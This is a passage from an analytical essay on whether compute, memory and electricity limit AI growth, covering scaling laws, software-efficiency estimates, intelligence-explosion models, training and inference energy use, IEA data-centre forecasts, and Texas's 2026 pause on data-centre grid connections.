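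Ownership could also be spread among citizens. A national fund with savings of 300,000 dollars per person, as in Norway, would provide each citizen with 9,000 dollars a year if it earned 3 per cent, which would help but would not replace most people's wages. A fund that owned compute could also recreate the problem it was meant to solve, because a government living on the fund's income would no longer need to tax its citizens. Giving people their own shares would avoid this, although someone with a few shares has almost no say over how a company uses its compute. Norway had elections, courts and a free press that could hold its government to account before the oil money arrived, and a country planning to live on income from AI would need them just as much.

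## Whether computing power is what limits AI's growth

All four views assume that AI cannot grow much without more computing power. If better algorithms could replace additional computing power, AI systems and their owners could keep using the chips they already had, and the people who supply chips and electricity would have much less leverage.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how much a model improves as its developers use more compute and data. Researchers measure improvement by the model's loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in compute reduced loss by about 11 per cent, over a very wide range.

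Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed formula. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat it as the basic model of training:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large both became. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Before Chinchilla, developers had been building models that were too large for their data. Gopher, an older model, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is higher, at 1.99,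 even though it used nearly as much compute.

Training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times as much data would take 100 times as much compute. The predicted loss would fall to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. The part of the loss that training can remove would halve, from 0.25 to 0.12, and halving it again would take another 100-fold increase in compute.

Small reductions in loss can accompany large gains in ability. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Their figures imply that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, close to the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8.

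### How reasoning models use compute

The formula describes pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting text. Since late 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful approaches more likely. They also let models write long chains of reasoning before answering. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, early reasoning models needed only about a tenth as much training compute to reach a given score on some science and mathematics tests.

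Reinforcement learning also improves with scale. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models did steadily better on competition mathematics as the company increased their training compute. But companies have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't calculate the benefits of scaling it as they can for pre-training.

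Longer reasoning uses extra compute for every answer, while better training uses it only once. If 100 million dollars of additional training saved one cent of reasoning per answer, it would pay for itself after 10 billion answers. Reasoning therefore moves some of the demand for compute from training to inference. It also gives more leverage to anyone who can cut off inference compute, because a company that lost half its chips would have to serve fewer customers or shorten its models' reasoning.

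### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers have spent more. At that rate, it multiplies by nearly three million in a decade. Training recent leading models has taken around 10^26 operations each, but companies rarely publish the number, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the data since 2024 as scarce.

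Part of this growth came from training runs, which have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI thinks that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. Unless developers used more chips to compensate, growth would then slow from 4.4-fold a year to about 3.1-fold.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than training compute has grown. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year, but its growth will slow towards 2.5-fold unless sales grow faster.

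AI developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows for a while, by taking chips from other uses. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 25 per cent to 100 per cent in about three years. After that, their use could grow only as fast as the industry could make chips.

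### How compute limits revenue

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published figures showing that the company's revenue had grown at almost exactly the same rate as its computing capacity. The last column of this table shows the ratio of the two.

| Year | Computing capacity (GW) | Annualised revenue (billions of dollars) | Revenue per GW (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
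| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | About 1.9 | Over 20 | About 10.5 |

Friar argued that with more compute OpenAI would have won customers and revenue faster. The figures fit this, but they would look much the same if demand grew first and OpenAI bought compute to meet it. Investors also pay for much of the compute. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had committed about 1.4 trillion dollars to computing over eight years. That averages 175 billion dollars a year, almost nine times its annualised revenue at the time.

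Shortages are better evidence that compute limits income, because a company that runs out of compute has to turn away paid work. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic has run short of compute even though Epoch AI estimates that its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

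Companies also have to ration compute among their own staff. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips that are running coding agents aren't available for training experiments, so an AI company's internal use alone can leave it short of compute.

### How fast better software reduces the need for compute

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of ability with less training compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls this software progress rather than algorithmic progress, because much of it may come from data. In 2024, he and his colleagues estimated that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025),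 from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years if the number of operations needed fell threefold each year, and about 5 × 10^20 if it fell 60-fold each year.

The two estimates measure different things. MIRI looked at catch-up, meaning the least compute that any developer has used to match an existing level of ability. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation, but a company developing the world's most capable model has no better model to copy. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and needed 3 per cent of its training compute. Such comparisons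 usually leave out the compute that trained the larger model.

MIRI also included post-training, the training that follows pre-training, but the threefold estimate did not. Neither measure includes the extra inference compute that reasoning models use.

Estimates also vary because researchers have few comparable models to work with. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If software improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244-million-fold in a year, which is implausible, but a few such pairs can distort an estimate. Statistical models reduce this problem by making stronger assumptions. One of Ho's models assumed that every company's software was equally good at any given time, and a critic calculated that without this assumption, the estimated rate might be up to nine times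 slower.

Some of the apparent progress in software may also come from growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending that trend to 10^23 operations gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold. A developer that had never increased its compute would have gained little from the same invention. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extending the trend by a factor of 100,000.

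Tests with a fixed, modest goal tend to give lower estimates. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical online essay, reports a similar 600-fold fall in cost, although cost also depends on chip prices.

Ho's best guess in February 2026 was about tenfold a year for all kinds of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2- and 50-fold. For a company at the frontier, a rate between about 3- and 10-fold seems more relevant than 60-fold. The higher estimates matter more to anyone who hopes to stop others from getting today's abilities, because the compute needed to copy those abilities may soon be easy to get.

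### Why savings have gone into larger models

In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the 2023 model GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost. IAPS argues that this did not make compute less important, because companies use such savings to train better models and serve more customers. It points out that no company has decided it no longer needs its chips and sold them off.

Competition helps explain why companies use efficiency gains to build better models instead of only cutting costs. If software becomes three times as efficient, a company can train last year's model with a third of the compute, or use the same compute as before and gain about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company that only cut costs would fall behind its competitors. Total compute use can also rise when inference becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for each task falls to a tenth and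 customers ask for 20 times as many tasks, total use doubles.

Software that works better at large scale favours companies that already have the most compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, these companies have also produced many of the most notable innovations, partly because they can hire the best researchers.

This pattern could end if an extra unit of compute stopped earning more than it cost. Smith and Restrepo disagree about how much that extra unit is worth. So far, software progress has increased its value by making each chip more productive.

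### Whether AI researchers would run short of compute

AI systems that could replace human AI researchers might improve their own software very quickly. Each improvement would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who could then make further improvements. People call the extreme version a software intelligence explosion. But researchers also need compute for experiments, which adding more researchers doesn't provide.

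How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour (σ). The higher σ is, the more easily extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. The table uses a standard economic formula that gives the two inputs equal weight. It shows research effort, which starts at 1, after research labour grows 100-fold and compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Highest research effort possible with unlimited labour |
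|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research effort with the difficulty of finding new ideas:

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past improvements affect the search for new ones. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

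If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to be greater than 1. If σ is 1, φ plus labour's share of λ has to be greater than 1. If σ is below 1, φ alone has to be greater than 1. Suppose that φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8 and labour's share is a half. An explosion happens if σ is above 1, because 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. It doesn't happen if σ is 1, because 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, or if σ is below 1, because φ is only 0.4. Whitfill and Wu think φ is unlikely to exceed 1, because if it did, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

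One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will multiply its compute per researcher by 2^σ. The study's estimate of 2.58 would mean using about six times as much compute per researcher.

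Their other estimate counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, which become more expensive as the models grow. It gives a σ of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers were useless without more experiments. The data therefore support opposite conclusions depending on whether research needs compute in general or large experiments in particular.

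Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and rough figures for research compute. They assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which would mean the rest used nine times as much as the final runs. A constant error in the ratio of research to training compute wouldn't affect their estimates of σ, but the estimates could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

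Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the most important advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. This supports the view that large experiments matter. AI researchers might partly overcome this limit by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If they could learn as much from experiments a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many with the same compute.

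Cunningham and colleagues take an approach that doesn't require σ. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding human researchers and compute. In their model, the answer is yes if

a × b × 6.5 > 1

Here, a is how much software improves for a given increase in research effort, and b is how much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index increases that effort. The 6.5 means that a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They set a at 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year. With a at 1, b has to be greater than about 0.15, so each point would have to make research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

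Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to 9 per cent when compounded over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain, but also that the value of each point is rising.

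Their conclusion depends on how fast software improves. If software improved tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But if AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point, which is below the threshold at either rate of software progress. Doubling is the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

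A shortage of compute could also stop an acceleration after it had started. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's ability is the smaller of T × A and T × T, where T is training compute and A is software quality. With T fixed at 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100. Improving A further has no effect until T increases. But they note that researchers may have found software that needs large amounts of compute because they expected to have it. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that didn't need it.

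Ho thinks compute will probably be a strong bottleneck, but he gives about a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. A strong bottleneck would let chip suppliers keep their leverage even after AI could do AI research. Without one, an AI might become much more capable on chips it already had, before anyone could refuse to sell it more.

### Which shortage comes first

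The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a forecast for data centres' electricity use in 2030 that is close to the previous year's, even though investment has grown rapidly. The agency explains that shortages make faster growth less likely. According to Asianet Newsable, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, identifies the main shortages as advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into a single unit), memory chips and power equipment, along with delays in connecting to the grid.

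*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's earlier findings, puts the wait at one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. A grid connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, can take up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS concludes that access to electricity is what limits American computing power.

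Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes a December 2025 article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think. One reason could be that electricity costs little compared with the revenue it supports. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, running 1 GW for a year costs about 0.9 billion dollars, while OpenAI's revenue was about 10 billion dollars per gigawatt. Paying double for electricity for a year would cost OpenAI about a month's revenue. A company in that position can afford expensive onsite power, batteries or a site in another state if that lets it open a data center sooner.

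The input with the longest wait isn't necessarily the first to limit growth. A developer that ordered its turbines in 2021 may have power today but still be waiting for chips. A buyer can move to the front of the queue for turbines by paying more, but high prices can't quickly increase the total supply.

In late 2026, the supply of memory and chip packaging is probably the tightest limit on the world's total computing power. Every leading AI chip needs both, whereas electricity can come from several sources and places. Epoch AI's finding that demand for chips still exceeds supply supports this, since companies would have less reason to compete for chips they didn't expect to be able to power. But at a particular site, grid connections and electrical equipment can be the tighter limit, as the finished but idle data halls show.

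Power could overtake memory as the tighter limit within a few years. The memory shortage could ease after 2027, while a gas turbine ordered now may not arrive until 2031. The 93 AI data centres that the agency tracks had a capacity of about 17 GW in September 2026 and would have about 50 GW when complete. If memory makers catch up with demand before those sites have power, leverage will move from them to utilities and the makers of turbines and transformers.

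## How much electricity training and inference use

As AI needs more electricity, it competes more with people for the supply, and large AI systems become harder to run unnoticed. Companies publish little about their electricity use, so outsiders mostly estimate it from the number of chips, the size of the buildings and a few official figures.

### The energy of one training run

A rough estimate needs only four numbers:

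energy = operations ÷ (peak speed of a chip × utilisation) × power per chip

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations on chips that can do 10^15 operations a second, about as fast as an Nvidia H100. At 35 per cent utilisation, each chip does 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run takes about 1.4 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or 397 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment and the cooling, the run uses 556 million kilowatt-hours, or about 0.56 TWh. That is about as much electricity as Seattle uses in three weeks, and about 0.1 per cent of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

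Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 165,000 chips and 230 megawatts (MW). Finishing in 200 days would take half as many chips and half the power, but the same energy.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. At 25 per cent utilisation the run would use 0.78 TWh. A run of 10^26 operations, which is closer to what recent leading models have needed, would use 0.11 TWh. Newer chips draw more power. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives 130 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip before cooling. But leading chips have also done 30 to 40 per cent more work per watt each year, so chips two years newer could do the same run with roughly 0.3 TWh.

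### How the estimate compares with published figures

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024, to check the formula. Training the largest version took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and, by Meta's count, 30.8 million hours on H100 chips. The formula predicts 30.2 million. The energy used is less certain. The run used about 22 gigawatt-hours if one counts only the chips, at their rated 700 watts, and about 43 if one also counts cooling and the rest of the equipment, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Two estimates for the same model can therefore differ by a factor of two.

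Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, used about 1.3 gigawatt-hours. The run in the example uses about 1,600 times as much compute but only about 430 times as much electricity, because chips have become more efficient.

The largest gaps come from what people count as training. If the final run took a tenth of the developer's research and development compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, developing the model in the example would take about 5.6 TWh, equivalent to drawing 0.64 GW for a year.

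A run that draws 230 MW would be hard to hide. Its power use would also follow an unusual pattern, because thousands of chips all calculate at once and then all exchange data. According to the IEA, the load of an AI data centre can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. Batteries or software can smooth these swings, though software may waste electricity. A developer could also spread the run over 20 sites drawing less than 12 MW each, but the chips would then have to exchange data over long distances.

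Running a finished model is easier to conceal than training a large one. A few racks draw only a few hundred kilowatts, so someone could run copies of a model in an ordinary commercial building. Electricity use is therefore a better guide to who is training large models than to who is running them.

### What a text request uses

In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). Google measured its own servers as they handled real requests. The figure includes energy used by the AI chips, other processors and memory, and idle backup machines, as well as the data centre's cooling and power losses, but not the energy used to train the model.

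Google's figure is a median, so it can't be multiplied by the number of prompts to find total energy use. If 90 prompts used 0.24 Wh each and another 10 used 24 Wh each, the median would be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be 2.6 Wh. The figure also covers only text prompts.

Other estimates for ordinary text requests are similar. OpenAI's Sam Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh in 2025, without explaining the calculation. Microsoft researchers modelled large commercial systems in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* and estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per request, with half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They also found that some well-known public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they assumed conditions unlike those of a large service, which handles many requests on the same chips at once. In a test that handles one request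 at a time, all of the power counts toward that request.

In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie concludes that the three estimates have converged on about 0.3 Wh per simple question, so ten questions use about as much electricity as running a microwave for ten seconds. All three come from companies that sell AI, and outsiders can't audit them. But the companies used different methods, and the estimates would have to be far too low for simple text requests to be an important use of electricity.

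### Reasoning, video and agents

The Microsoft researchers estimate that long reasoning and agentic queries use over ten times as much energy as ordinary ones. These queries produce more tokens, and the system can handle fewer of them at once.

The IEA compared several types of model and task using tests by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its estimates ranged from 0.05 to 50 Wh per task, a thousandfold difference. The tests are good for comparing models because they ran under the same conditions, but they counted only the GPUs' electricity and did not reproduce an efficient commercial service. The IEA did not measure the figures for agents but calculated them by assuming that an agent would call a model four to six times in a row. A coding agent that worked for hours could make far more calls.

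Generating a high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a short text reply, according to the IEA, and a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much, depending on its length and resolution. If a text reply uses 0.3 Wh, a video that takes a thousand times as much would use 300 Wh, about the same as running a microwave for 18 minutes. Energy use varies too much across these kinds of requests to calculate an average without knowing how many of each people make.

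### How the total divides between training and inference

The IEA states that the balance of AI's energy use has shifted "decisively" from training to inference, but does not publish figures for the split. The available figures are older and disagree. In 2022, Patterson and colleagues reported that inference had used about three-fifths of Google's machine-learning electricity in each of the previous three years. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $2 billion on inference. Spending is only a rough guide to electricity use. Google was also already using AI in products with billions of users, while OpenAI was spending heavily on new models.

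The growth in users and agents since then makes the IEA's conclusion plausible for the industry as a whole, though it may not hold for every developer. Training and inference also overlap more than they used to, because a model attempting problems during reinforcement learning does the same kind of computation as one answering a customer.

Simple chat accounts for very little of either total. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At 0.34 Wh each, they would use 0.31 TWh a year, less than the training run in the example. OpenAI's computing capacity of about 1.9 GW that year could have used up to 16.6 TWh if it had run constantly. The IEA makes a similar calculation for 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches. Even at 1 Wh each, a high estimate, they would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1 per cent of what data centres use now.

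The rest of the capacity must be for training, video, agents and business customers, or for growth that companies expect. The IEA notes that none of the companies that disclosed their energy use per query has said how it will divide its capacity among these uses.

### What all data centres use

The world's data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of 17 per cent. Use at AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of AI chips, grew by 50 per cent over the same year. The IEA expects these sites to use 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, which implies that they used at most about 155 TWh in 2025. On these figures, they used less than a third of all data centre electricity in 2025 but accounted for about 50 of the 70 TWh added that year. The amount used by AI itself is less certain, because some AI runs in ordinary data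 centres.

The IEA raised its 2030 forecast slightly between April and November 2026, when the new figure appeared in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Asianet Newsable reports that AI-optimised sites account for about 75 per cent of the growth in that forecast.

| | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 forecast (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres (April) | At most about 155 | 465 |
| All data centres (April) | 485 | 950 |
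| All data centres (November) | 485 | 1,000 |
| All electricity use worldwide | 28,600 | 33,600 |

The last row combines a forecast for 2030 with a later count for 2025 by the IEA (2026). Data centres' share of the world's electricity would rise from about 1.7 per cent to about 3 per cent, and they would account for roughly a tenth of the growth in demand. The rest would come from other uses, including factories, electric vehicles and air conditioning.

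Data centres matter more in the United States, which has about half of the world's capacity. The IEA expects American electricity use to grow by more than 420 TWh over five years. Data centres account for about half of that growth, which is an average of about 24 GW of additional demand.

The US government's EIA forecasts in its November 2026 outlook, as reported by CNA (2026), that American electricity use will rise from a record 4,216 TWh in 2025 to 4,306 TWh in 2026 and 4,370 TWh in 2027. Sales to commercial customers, which include most data centres, are forecast to rise by 54 TWh in 2026, and sales to homes by 27 TWh. The commercial figure also includes offices and shops, so it is only an upper limit on the growth from commercial data centres. Total growth of about 2 per cent a year is modest by historical standards but much faster than American utilities had become used to.

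### Capacity, construction and actual use

News reports often give a data centre's size in gigawatts, which is the most power it could draw, not the amount it uses. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports the IEA's estimate that data centres worldwide have 120 GW of capacity. At full capacity they would use 1,050 TWh a year, but in 2025 they used 485 TWh, about 46 per cent of that. Use is lower than capacity because operators keep spare equipment in case of failures, servers are not always busy, and companies fill new buildings gradually. Multiplying a site's capacity by the hours in a year therefore gives a maximum, which may be more than twice the real figure.

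Announced capacity is even less certain, because companies usually announce what a site will have when every phase is complete. The 93 AI sites in the IEA's satellite survey reached a combined 17 GW in September 2026, up from under 2 GW two years earlier, but two-thirds of their planned capacity did not yet exist.

Even the 17 GW is an estimate of capacity, not a measurement of electricity use. In its April report on American sites, the IEA estimated capacity from completed floor space. Satellite images can show that a hall is finished, but not whether it contains chips or has a grid connection. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* (2026) mistakenly reports 17 GW as the world's data centre capacity, although it later gives the correct figure of 120 GW.

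The April survey covered 21 very large AI sites in the United States, with planned capacities from 600 MW to 5 GW. Together they had a little over 6 GW built, or about 0.3 GW each on average. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW. If it ran constantly at that power, it would use 8.3 TWh a year, nearly as much as Seattle. At that rate, it would take less than a month to use the 0.56 TWh needed for the training run in the example. A 5 GW site could use up to 44 TWh a year, but no site of that size is operating yet.

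### Why total use rises while each task takes less energy

According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies that the median prompt used nearly 8 Wh a year earlier.

Better chips explain only a small part of this, since their performance per watt rises by 30 to 40 per cent a year. Software contributes more. Smaller models can now match older, larger ones. Operators process requests in batches, store results they will need again, and do the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which takes less energy. More efficient buildings help too. A data centre that uses 1.6 units of electricity for every unit its computing equipment needs could save a quarter of its electricity by reducing that to 1.2. But the best sites are already at 1.1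 or 1.2, so they have little to gain.

An invented example shows how total use can still rise when each text request takes less energy. Suppose people make 1 billion text requests a day at 0.3 Wh each, for a total of 300 megawatt-hours. A year later, a text request takes only 0.03 Wh, and people make 3 billion requests a day. If all of them were for text, total use would fall to 90 megawatt-hours. But suppose a tenth of them go to agents and take 3 Wh each, 100 times as much as a text request. The 2.7 billion text requests then take 81 megawatt-hours and the 300 million agent requests take 900 megawatt-hours. The total is 981 megawatt-hours a day, more than three times what it was before the efficiency gain.

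In this example, the change in what people ask for affects electricity use more than the number of requests does. The IEA calls the effect the Jevons paradox, after the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. Lower prices are one cause, because few people would pay last year's prices for an agent that needed hundreds of times as much computing. But agents have also become more capable, so people would use them more even if prices had stayed the same.

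The chip shortage is another reason efficiency hasn't reduced total electricity use. A company with more customers than it can serve keeps its chips busy. If each request takes half as much computing, the company serves twice as many requests on the same chips, which draw about as much power as before. Electricity use then depends mainly on how many chips the industry installs and how much power each one draws. Efficiency would reduce it only if companies ran out of profitable uses for the capacity they saved.

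### How reliable the forecasts are

Data centre electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005 and again between 2017 and 2022, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary of the agency's 2025 report. After each surge, growth slowed as companies made their equipment and software more efficient. If use had kept doubling every five years after 2005, it would have grown more than fivefold by 2017.

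In January 2024 the IEA warned that data centres, including cryptocurrency mining, could use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. It now expects data centres to reach that level in 2030. The difference is not entirely a forecasting error, because the earlier figure was the top of a wide range and counted more activities, but many people repeated that figure as a prediction. The agency's forecast for 2025 was accurate, although a single year is an easy test.

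The forecast for 2030 depends on AI's electricity use growing much more slowly than it has recently. If total use kept growing by 17 per cent a year, it would reach about 1,060 TWh, close to the forecast. But if AI-focused sites alone kept growing by 50 per cent a year, they would use nearly 1,200 TWh by 2030. The IEA's forecast of 465 TWh for these sites implies growth of about 25 per cent a year.

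The agency expects this slowdown because supply is limited. It bases its forecast on how many servers manufacturers are likely to ship. Analysts it cites estimate that there will be enough high-bandwidth memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. In the central forecast, yearly shipments of AI chips grow by a factor of only 2.2 between 2025 and 2030.

That is a sharp break with recent years, in which the computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If chips become 30 to 40 per cent more efficient each year, the electrical power they need grows by 80 to 90 per cent. The IEA has good reasons to think this can't continue while memory is scarce, but its case for slow growth is weaker for the last years of the decade, when new memory factories should be open. The agency itself sees more chance of higher use after 2030. A fall in investment would slow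 growth, and the IEA's pessimistic case combines weaker spending with local limits on electricity.

Requests for grid connections are a much worse guide. In Texas, large electricity users had requested about 63 GW by December 2024, 130 GW four months later, and more than 230 GW by January 2026. Most of these requests were for data centres. The Texas grid's record demand is 85 GW. Developers may ask for more power than they need, or apply in several places and build in only one. The IEA concludes that only a limited and uncertain share of these projects will go ahead. Its forecast avoids much of this problem because it uses server shipments, which count each server once even if a developer applies for power in several places.

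Poor disclosure affects even the figures for past electricity use. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used about 110 TWh in their data centres in 2024, roughly a quarter of the world total. For Amazon's cloud business, the IEA had to estimate electricity use from data on water. The total of 485 TWh is a careful estimate rather than a sum of meter readings. Forecasters have even less data for estimating how much of the total AI uses, or which tasks use it.

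### A small share of the world's electricity and a large share of some regions'

On current forecasts, data centres will not use enough electricity by 2030 to deprive people of energy on a global scale. Electricity is expected to provide 24 per cent of the energy that people and businesses consume in 2030, so if data centres used 3 per cent of electricity, they would use about 0.7 per cent of all energy. AI's indirect effects could be larger. The IEA estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, the additional production and spending could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. Growth would have to be far greater than this for the owners of AI to outbid people for energy, as Smith worries they could.

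Some places are much closer to that situation because data centres cluster. Data centres use 20 to 30 per cent of the electricity in some of the states and metropolitan areas where they are concentrated. Over half of the capacity that developers are building or have announced is in existing clusters. In Northern Virginia, nearly every planned project is inside the existing cluster or next to it.

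The largest AI sites are often near cities. Of the 21 American sites in the IEA's survey, 19 are within 65 kilometres of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people. The agency expects many of them to use far more power than the nearby city when complete. A site drawing a steady 1 GW would add about 0.03 per cent to the world's electricity use, but it would raise peak demand by a fifth on a grid that peaks at 5 GW.

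## Whether communities and governments can withhold electricity and land

If electricity becomes the tightest limit on AI, utilities and the governments that regulate them will gain leverage over AI developers. They can use that leverage only if they are willing to refuse a connection and developers can't easily get electricity another way. Several American states and towns refused in 2026, and their experience gives some evidence on both conditions.

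### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to audit every data centre seeking to join the state's main grid, and to approve no more connections until the audit was complete. The same day, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs that grid, stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more permission to switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT also postponed "Batch Zero", its first group study of large new users.

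By then, large users had asked for 474 GW, about twice as much as in January and five times the grid's record demand. About 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), developers must disclose for the audit each project's financing and tax breaks, expected power and water use, plans to limit noise and other nuisances, and who controls it.

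The order covers data centres of every type and size in ERCOT's queue. It probably doesn't cover sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, or sites that make all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). In September, Abbott made it harder to build self-powered sites by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing data centres the air pollution permits that gas plants need.

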